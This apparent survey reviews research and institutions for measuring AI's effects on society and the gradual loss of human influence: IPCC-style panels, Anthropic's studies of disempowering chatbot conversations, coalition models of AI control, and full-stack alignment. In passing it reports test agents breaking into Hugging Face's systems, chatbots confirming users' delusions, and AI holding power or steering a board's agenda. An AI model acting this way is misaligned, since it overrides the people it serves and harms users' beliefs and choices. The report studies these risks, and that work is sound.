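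Under New York State's law, an employer whose tool has such an effect must show that the tool is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. A court can therefore consider whether the tool works, which the city's audit does not test. A poor impact ratio published under the city's law could also help an applicant sue under the state's, which gives employers another reason to decide that the city's law does not cover them.

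### What the formulas left out

The history partly supports the suspicion that formulas drew attention towards what researchers could compute. An auditor applying Cleary's or Cole's definition to hiring would need to know how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which employers never find out. An impact ratio requires only a list of who applied and who got through. Test makers similarly turned in the 1970s from the fairness of whole tests to the bias of single questions, for which they already had the data. Narayanan adds that the makers of hiring tools got good publicity from bias audits without letting independent researchers test whether the tools worked.

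But the theorists were probably not the main reason New York's law is weak. Its impact ratio resembles a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for employment tests in 1978, long before COMPAS. The law's biggest weakness is its narrow definition of who must be audited, which is a legal choice unrelated to the formula. Narayanan himself says it is hard to know whether small technical improvements delay larger reforms or merely fail to bring them about.

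Quantitative researchers can also study larger questions, such as whether courts should detain people for what they might do. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. People considered even short jail stays so harmful that a court could justify detention only for someone very likely to commit a serious crime. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify such people. Their survey depends on how people answer hypothetical questions.

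Researchers who try to measure people's influence over institutions should expect several reasonable definitions that conflict. They also face a harder version of the framing trap, because no audit of a single decision would detect the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

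## The institutions that let these fields form

Psychologists almost stopped working on formal definitions of fairness after 1976, although the definitions were good enough that computer scientists rediscovered them forty years later. Research on job training programmes kept growing despite equally awkward findings. The quality of the ideas does not explain the difference, so scholars who study how fields form look at the people and organisations around them.

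### Experts, recruits and distrusted officials

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described *epistemic communities*, networks of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When officials do not understand a problem, they turn to these experts, who gain influence by advising governments or working for them. Ozone was one of Haas's main examples, and it fits well. The World3 modelers also shared a causal model and a policy aim, but they did not win over any government, despite reaching a huge audience. Program evaluators have kept their clients for decades with very little causal theory. They agree on what counts as evidence, which may matter more than agreeing on causes.

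The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued in 2005 that a new academic movement is more likely to succeed if high-status scholars back it, if it can offer jobs, money and prestige, and if it has places to recruit other academics, such as laboratories and conferences. Its leaders also need to present their ideas in terms that colleagues already respect. Randomised trials in development economics had all of this, and value sensitive design had it on a smaller scale. Value sensitive design has lasted, but it has had little effect on the companies it studies. Frickel and Gross can explain why a field survives in universities, but not why people elsewhere do or don't use its results.

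In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. A 1936 law allowed the US Army Corps of Engineers to build flood defences only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects, so the Corps developed increasingly detailed rules for calculating benefits. French state engineers were at least as good at mathematics, but their position was secure, so they could rely more on their own judgement. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His argument helps explain why the American poverty line has survived so much criticism, since an official who changed it would have to defend the new one. It explains Kuznets's accounts less well, because La Follette wanted information and had no decision to defend.

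These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. A field might need expert agreement to get a hearing (Haas), recruits to last (Frickel and Gross), and distrust to get its numbers into law (Porter).

### Conditions that recur

The earlier cases also point to some more practical conditions:

| Condition | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A client obliged to act | Spectrum auctions | Public consultations on chatbots |
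| Independent, long-term funding | Swiss ozone measurements | Project Cybersyn |
| Compulsory access to data | California's reports on self-driving cars | New York's audits of hiring tools |
| Common datasets | Evaluations of job training | Value sensitive design |
| Training and jobs | Disease surveillance | Social indicators |
| A visible failure | Polio vaccination in 1955 | World3 |

Training and jobs also help a field form. In 1951 Langmuir founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which pays young doctors and scientists to spend two years investigating outbreaks. Many of them later joined state health departments, so the CDC was training the people who would send it reports and act on its advice. Specialists in social indicators had no comparable employer.

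The table can't test these conditions, because they came from the same cases. The conditions can also conflict. The client with the strongest reason to act often pays for the research, and may not want to hear that its policy failed.

### How the IPCC works

People who want a lasting scientific body for AI usually start from the IPCC, the climate panel that the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. It does no research of its own. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* explains the IPCC's procedure to the designers of a similar panel on drug-resistant infections.

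The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a panel of 195 governments. They commission reports, approve the outlines and elect a bureau of experts to lead the work. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects them. Two coordinating authors lead each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The hundreds of authors are unpaid, and outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors addressed about 78,000 comments.

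Finally, government delegates agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The scientists can veto wording that misrepresents the evidence, according to Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Delegates have weakened or removed passages, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations. Hughes adds that officials learn the science by reviewing the drafts.

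The IPCC has completed six rounds of reports, each taking five to eight years. By the time an AI panel on that schedule published its first findings, companies would have long since replaced the models it had studied.

The need for consensus also affects a report's content. Bommasani notes that critics think authors agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, and so may play down extreme ones. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because nobody could estimate it reliably. The report stated the exclusion, but many readers remembered only the range. An AI panel would be most tempted to leave out extreme risks, because AI experts disagree about these most.

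Money influences the reports too. The government of each working group's developed-country co-chair normally pays for the group's small support office, and Hughes found that those co-chairs' research networks dominated the assessments. Industry has also tried to influence the process. In 1995 members of the Global Climate Coalition, an American business group, appeared to be working with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates to slow the approval of a summary. The IPCC then restricted such groups' right to intervene.

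### Assessment panels for AI

Countries at the British government's AI summit in November 2023 commissioned the first imitation. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 and the second in early 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first edition, with advice from representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It made no policy recommendations. The experts have full control over the text, which is why they can publish every year, but no government has to accept any of it. The reports deal mainly with the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition also covers the labour market and human autonomy, but it can only summarise evidence that others have published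 or companies have released.

The UN's panel has a wider remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Its first report, published on 1 July, three months after the members began meeting, covers employment, human rights, democracy and culture as well as safety. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that researchers cannot yet tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, and that the path from individual use of AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood". Existing studies mostly measure effects at single moments rather than how they accumulate, which anyone studying gradual disempowerment would need to know.

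The panel has also issued shorter briefs. It announced one in September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This visible failure helped to set the agenda. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November notice from the UN Innovation Network, summarises another brief, which found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. The panel's next annual report should be ready for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

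The panel works faster than the IPCC because it skips much of the IPCC's procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, but richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence it. The founding resolution did not say how the panel should set its own rules, and its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. As a result, the panel can respond to an incident within months, but governments have never formally approved its findings.

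Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticize the panel for not publishing its members' financial interests or the amounts and conditions of its donations. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. They also object that the July report hides disagreement behind a broad consensus and relies on developers' evidence while warning against it. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations of interest confidential, but it has a committee to review them, and the UN panel could set one up quickly.

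In 2025, Bommasani proposed that an existing organisation, NeurIPS, help researchers reach consensus on policy questions. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani argues that the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and identifies existing agreement, but that nobody organises the arguments through which researchers might come to agree. He suggests starting with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

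His two sample topics are which tests of AI models to trust and how much computing power should bring a model under regulation. He chose them because they depend heavily on technical expertise. That makes agreement more likely, but the topics leave out most of the questions about wages, government and culture that society-level alignment involves. AI researchers have no special authority on those questions, and a consensus among them might carry little weight with economists or voters.

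None of these bodies can compel a company to hand over data. The IPCC cannot either, but it can draw on public weather records and the greenhouse gas inventories that governments must submit under the climate convention.

### Who holds the data and the researchers

Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to figures the UN panel cites. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and developers largely design the tests of their own models. Companies also hold the records of what people use chatbots for, and some publish summaries. The panel notes that companies have no common method for producing these summaries while protecting privacy, so researchers cannot easily combine or check the figures.

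Companies employ many of the people who could do the checking. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI doctorates in North America were going into industry, up from about 21% in 2004. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money. Excluding industry employees would remove some of the best-informed experts, but without published declarations of interest, it is hard for readers to judge how much weight to give their advice. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes one panel member, the Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, an academic who is far more worried about AI, made a similar point at the same event, so Barral's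 employer does not necessarily explain her view.

Governments already have the power to demand more. Tucker and colleagues describe how the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A government that can do that could also require usage statistics by law. The EU's Digital Services Act is a possible model. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator, which can order the largest online platforms and search engines to provide internal data for studies of risks to society. Legislators wrote the act mainly for social media and search, but they could write similar rules for AI companies.

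Much of the evidence on society-level effects is also held outside AI companies, in tax, payroll and school records. The UN panel contrasts two studies of AI's effect on work. A Danish study, which linked a survey to compulsory state records, found almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. An American study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. It used records from ADP, a private payroll company, and so depended on the company's permission. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions change what AI does to workers. That may be right, but the studies also covered different workers and used different data, so the comparison cannot establish it.

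### Institutes, evaluators and grants

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. In 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and AI help with making weapons, and they rely largely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. In July 2026 the UN panel called the institutions that provide independent assessments "embryonic".

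In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. These evaluators could see tests that a company would not otherwise publish, but a company can withdraw its promise or interpret it narrowly. Checking whether a model obeys instructions also would not show what happens to a town whose employers all buy it. To study that, evaluators would also need records of who uses the model and for what, and the right to publish their findings.

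Funding for research on societal effects is growing from a low level. In 2024 the British institute announced grants of up to £8.5 million for work on making society more resilient to AI. In October 2025 a group of American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for work on democracy, jobs, education, culture and security. This money is less dependent on AI companies than most AI research funding, and $100 million a year could support several research centres. But five years is short for a series of measurements. The Swiss ozone observers had been taking measurements for nearly fifty years before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer.

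## Research since 2025 on measuring and engineering society-level alignment

In the early 2020s, some researchers were already studying how to align AI with society as a whole. Since Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, researchers have proposed indicators of AI's role in society, searched chatbot conversations for signs that users were losing their own judgement, modelled group decisions mathematically and outlined new institutions. The things they have measured well are mostly easier to observe than people's influence over their society.

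### Indicators of AI's role

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose two indicators, AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they propose measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI creates and how common close relationships between people and AI become. For politics, they propose measuring AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, since people cannot easily control laws they do not understand. Some of these data would be hard to collect. For example, national accounts do not report AI's share of output separately, because they record most of the income from AI as profits of the companies that own it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with related news.

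The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, which is based on samples of conversations with the company's Claude models. In the first edition, Anthropic classified 57% of conversations as *augmentation*, in which the person and the AI work on a task together, and 43% as *automation*, in which the person hands the task over. By September 2025, the share of conversations in which users simply told Claude to complete a task had risen from 27% to 39%.

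Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, classified 249,834 conversations on Claude's website from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. The 18.2% figure is not comparable with the earlier 43% because the two teams used different definitions. Rates also differed widely between tasks. The AI worked largely alone in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones, such as legal contracts.

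These results are mildly reassuring, but an AI model classified the conversations. For each question, Shao and colleagues tested the model's instructions on ten conversations. The model at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time, and they rewrote the instructions until it agreed every time. Perfect agreement on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million conversations. The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent products, where people probably hand over more of the work.

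### Separating help from loss of control

Even accurate figures on AI use would be hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control of their product, or they may be building things they could not have built alone. Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the loss of human agency at the American research institute RAND, says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps.

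The post suggests several other kinds of evidence, including whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who paints a picture she has planned controls the result more fully than one who types prompts and picks the best image. Researchers could similarly test managers' control over an AI system by asking them to forecast its decisions before seeing them. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, although those who have come to rely on a system may not notice what they have lost.

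The post's most practical suggestion is to test whether human supervisors are *rubber-stamping*, or approving AI decisions without really checking them. Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking. Suppose reviewers in two offices each look at 1,000 recommendations and override 20. An auditor then slips 50 deliberate errors into each office's work:

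| | Wrong recommendations | Caught by reviewers | Override rate | Deliberate errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 2% | 50 of 50 |
| Office B | 100 | 20 | 2% | 10 of 50 |

The two offices have the same override rate, but the deliberate errors reveal the problem in the second. A commenter on the post points out that auditors tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect, and that such tests don't account for institutional incentives. A reviewer may spot a mistake and still let it through for fear of liability, or an organisation may take too long to act on the warning.

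### Three forms of situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment inside individual conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

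| Form | How AI could cause it | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | It convinces the person that the forest is degraded scrubland | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | It pressures the person into putting the economy above nature | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | It drafts a public comment that misstates the person's view | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

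Under this definition, losing a skill is not disempowerment in itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is not disempowered. Ordinary deference, such as following a doctor's advice, counts as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with the person's values.

A transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they do after the chat, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of disempowerment. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

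The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would still produce 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

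In the typical case of reality distortion, the AI emphatically agreed with something the user already believed rather than inventing a falsehood. For example, some users believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were working together to persecute them, and they built on each confirmation. In cases of action distortion, users often asked for complete scripts for messages to partners or relatives. Some sent these messages and came back to say they regretted it.

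### How accurate the ratings are

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Rare conditions are also hard to count, as epidemiologists know from disease screening. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The count could also be too low, since the first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations that contained moderate or severe signs. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

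They also looked for *actualised* disempowerment, where users adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of the first in 0.048% of conversations and of the second in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. Following the same people across many conversations, or interviewing them, would give better evidence. The figures also come from a single company, and other companies' models and users may behave differently.

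### Why users approve of flagged conversations

Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three forms of disempowerment. The share was lower than average where users had clearly come to regret a judgement or an action. It was still higher than average where they had adopted a false belief, which is a problem for any measure that relies on asking people.

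It could also affect how companies build AI. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The model neither favored nor penalized such answers, so raw user ratings would probably be a worse guide for training than this model.

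The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. As with AI incident reports, the share could have risen for several possible reasons, such as people becoming more willing to confide in chatbots or different people leaving ratings. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase.

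Situational disempowerment is only loosely connected to gradual disempowerment. The researchers argue that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if these teams' work reflects distorted values, economic and cultural life could drift away from what people want. But they accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without much situational disempowerment. For example, an accountant who loses her job to AI loses some of her influence over the economy, even if all her conversations with chatbots were accurate and respectful.

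### Counting decisive coalitions

Formal models start from collective decisions instead. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND in April, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would lose that power when any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

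Take a board with five seats that decides by majority vote. Any three members can win, so there are (5 × 4 × 3)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 10 minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over the seats one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

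Replacing the first person with an AI removes only one human member but cuts the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. With two AI seats, people still hold a majority, but they can outvote the AI members only if all three people agree. After one more replacement, the AI members can pass anything they agree on, and people need at least one AI vote to pass anything.

Moon and Boudreaux call this process *AI enfranchisement*. Their second mechanism is *human disenfranchisement*, in which people leave the decision. If two of the five members left and nobody replaced them, a winning coalition would still be entirely human, but it would need only two members instead of three. An analyst therefore needs to track both the size and the composition of coalitions.

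In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The coalition's composition matters here too, because it could be a human dictator or a board of five people who can act only unanimously. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain decisive power if AI held all of it: the AI systems might not agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be very costly.

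Another formal model suggests how people could lose those skills even if AI gave excellent advice. In the model, as MIT describes it, people who get good answers from AI have less reason to learn for themselves, even though their learning adds to the knowledge everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can make society better off overall, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good by letting shared knowledge fall below a critical level.

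Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider setting a minimum number of people for decisive coalitions on matters such as elections and military action, and that organisations test whether they could still return to human decision-making. Boudreaux and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model would affect human decisions. These proposals would be fairly easy to apply to a board or a court, where the members and voting rules are known.

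They are harder to apply to a whole society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no defined place where authority lies, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control system. Even armies, which have formal chains of command, lack an agreed measure. In June, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for more research towards a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment in military AI.

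### What seat counts miss

AI can also control a decision without having a vote. Moon and Boudreaux call their third mechanism *agenda control*, in which an AI system shapes the options that people get to consider. Suppose all five board members are human and have to choose one building project, with these preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Road | Clinic | School |
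| Two | Clinic | School | Road |
| One | School | Road | Clinic |

The road would beat the clinic by three votes to two, the clinic would beat the school by four to one, and the school would beat the road by three to two. Now suppose the board uses an AI system to reduce the three proposals to a shortlist of two:

| AI leaves out | Board votes on | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| School | Road or clinic | Road |
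| Road | Clinic or school | Clinic |
| Clinic | School or road | School |

The AI system can choose the winner, but all ten minimal coalitions contain only humans. The system would have less power if the members' preferences were not cyclical. If one project could beat each of the others, the system could keep it off the shortlist, but there would be at least one other project it could not make win. Either way, an auditor would need a record of what the AI left out, and the members might not know that anything was missing.

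AI can also influence people who see every option. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) develops a measure of the power a person loses to an AI that can only give advice. It compares what the person could have achieved at the start with what they achieve on the path they take. A companion measure of the AI's power must be zero if the AI's messages have no effect on events. The theory assumes the person has a single known set of goals, which avoids assumptions about what people in general want. To apply it to real people, researchers would have to find out what those people's goals are.

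### The case for full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the broadest plan for designing a solution. The "stack" is the levels of society, from individual users through platforms and companies to markets and governments. The plan is to align AI and all these institutions with what people value, because incentives at one level can distort values at another. For example, a user may want meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and investors measure as quarterly revenue. A company could increase both users and revenue by making its product addictive, without giving anyone more connection.

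They blame this partly on how designers represent values. The most common method is to record people's preferences, usually from their choices. But recorded preferences don't include the reasons behind them. If someone puts work before family, the record looks the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from an employer. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, similarly questions the assumption that an AI system aligned with preferences is also aligned with values.

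*Deep Value Benchmark* provides some evidence that this matters. It presents AI models with choices in which a deeper value and a superficial preference occur together, then with choices in which they conflict. For example, a user might always pick answers that are both honest and formal, and then have to choose between an honest, casual answer and a dishonest, formal one. The nine models tested generally followed the superficial preference, and larger models were not reliably better.

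The other common method is to write values down as text, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that a principle's wording does not determine how to apply it. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving answers. Written values can also include slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered view or just political loyalty.

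Preferences can still be useful despite these weaknesses. Edelman and colleagues list kidney exchange and school choice, two successes of market design, among the uses of preference models. Patients who need a kidney and parents who rank schools usually know fairly clearly what they want. The criticism is stronger for social media and chatbots, which can change what their users want.

### Thick models of value

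The proposed alternative is *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values are best. A model might include only things that people consider part of living well, which would exclude wealth because it is only a means to other ends. It might require a value or norm to come from a real moral situation or an accepted social practice, to hold up from several points of view, or to improve on an earlier one in a way that people can explain.

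The most developed example is *moral graph elicitation*, which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues described in 2024 after trying it on a representative sample of Americans. They asked participants how a chatbot should respond to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. In an interview with an AI model, each participant worked out what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion decided it should help the girl consult trusted mentors or connect the choice with her own faith and conscience.

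Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph and used an algorithm to find the values that the group considered wisest. 89% of participants agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value was not selected.

This level of agreement is impressive on such a divisive subject, but the interview may have produced part of it. A devout participant could object that their value was obedience to scripture, and that the researchers had replaced it with something milder. The figure also measures how fair the process seemed to participants. The method does not include using the winning values to produce a chatbot's answers, so the result does not show that those answers would be better.

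### Five applications and few tests

Edelman and colleagues apply thick models to five areas:

| Area | Failure they want to prevent | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An engaging assistant makes lonely people dependent on it | Assistants that help users work out what they value |
| Social norms | An AI moderator bans minority users for reclaiming slurs | Systems that learn norms from how groups behave |
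| Negotiation | AI agents turn a minor trade dispute into cyberattacks | Commitments based on values, and terms that each side can justify |
| The economy | Companies neglect people whose labour they no longer need | Intermediaries that pay suppliers for benefits to customers |
| Regulation | An AI system obtains permits for a project before the residents it would displace can respond | AI representatives that act quickly on residents' recorded values |

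The economic proposal comes closest to responding directly to gradual disempowerment, because it would give companies a reason to serve people whose labour they do not need. Suppose an intermediary represents 10,000 users of an AI assistant. It pays the company $8 a month for each user and another $20 for each one who benefits by their own standards. If half benefit, the company receives $180,000 a month. Helping 2,000 more people would raise this to $220,000, but so would persuading 2,000 people to report a benefit they had not received, which is the kind of corruption Campbell described. The study of Claude conversations suggests that such persuasion would not always be difficult. The users would also need a source of money to pay the intermediary.

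In June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute, which leads the programme, announced plans for an experiment related to such intermediaries. The paper published in December still listed ways to measure benefit and resist manipulation among its open questions, and described thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The programme includes more than 30 researchers, according to the institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*. On the five questions, the researchers have a possible way to elicit values but have not yet shown that any institution built on it works better than an existing one.

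### Power concentration as the clearer problem

Some critics think researchers are measuring the wrong thing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that the most convincing gradual disempowerment scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. It treats the concept as a useful way to think about those two dangers rather than as an important separate risk, with a partial exception for AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how technology becomes embedded in society.

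Defenders reply that the first objection depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants, competition between institutions could still leave everyone with less influence. Critics also suggest that people could keep a share of AI's profits through taxes or investment funds, but defenders doubt that ordinary funds could keep up with such a fast-changing economy.

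Power concentration is easier to define because its beneficiaries can be identified, and economists already measure who owns wealth and companies. A general measure of human influence can miss power concentration entirely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 but acknowledges that the scale does not show how influence is distributed among people. A country whose ruler controlled everything through obedient AI systems could score close to 1.

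The same problem can arise on the five-seat board. Suppose it has three human members and two AI members, and both AI members vote as the human chair instructs. The chair then controls three votes and wins every time. One person holds all the power, and the other two have lost as much influence as if the AI members had taken control themselves. The coalition table still shows one all-human coalition and nine mixed ones, which makes it look as if people are sharing power with AI.

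## Why AI-driven social change may resist these methods

Even if researchers agreed on an index of how much influence people have over their institutions, they would still have to notice when it fell, work out whether AI was responsible, and find somebody able to act. Researchers managed the equivalent steps for ozone depletion, but there are several reasons to think AI will make them harder.

### Waiting for a trend to show

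Imagine that the index runs from 0 to 100 and falls by half a point a year. Its monthly values typically differ from the trend by 1 point, and one month's deviation has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, because a scandal or recession affects people's answers for a long time. The formula that Weatherhead and her colleagues derived for ozone gives a detection time of

[(3.3 × 1/0.5) × √((1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8))]<sup>2/3</sup> = 19.8<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 7.3 years.

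AI could change enormously in that time. Researchers often track its progress by the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4 to 4.2 months since late 2024. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would double 22 times during the wait. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 4 million hours, or some 2,000 years of full-time work.

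That extrapolation is too uncertain to take literally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

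The pace could also increase. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

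Researchers can shorten the wait for a social trend if the effect is larger or if they can observe many places at once:

| | Years to detect | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| The index above | 7.3 | 22 |
| Decline four times as steep | 2.9 | 9 |
| Average of 25 regions with unrelated noise | 2.5 | 8 |
| Average of 25 regions that share half of the variance | 5.9 | 18 |

Averaging across regions removes noise local to each one, but not shocks they share, such as a national recession. If half of the variance is shared, the wait would still be 5.8 years even with a million regions.

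Usage logs can reveal large changes sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But this is the company's own measurement of what AI can do, and such logs do not show whether people have lost control.

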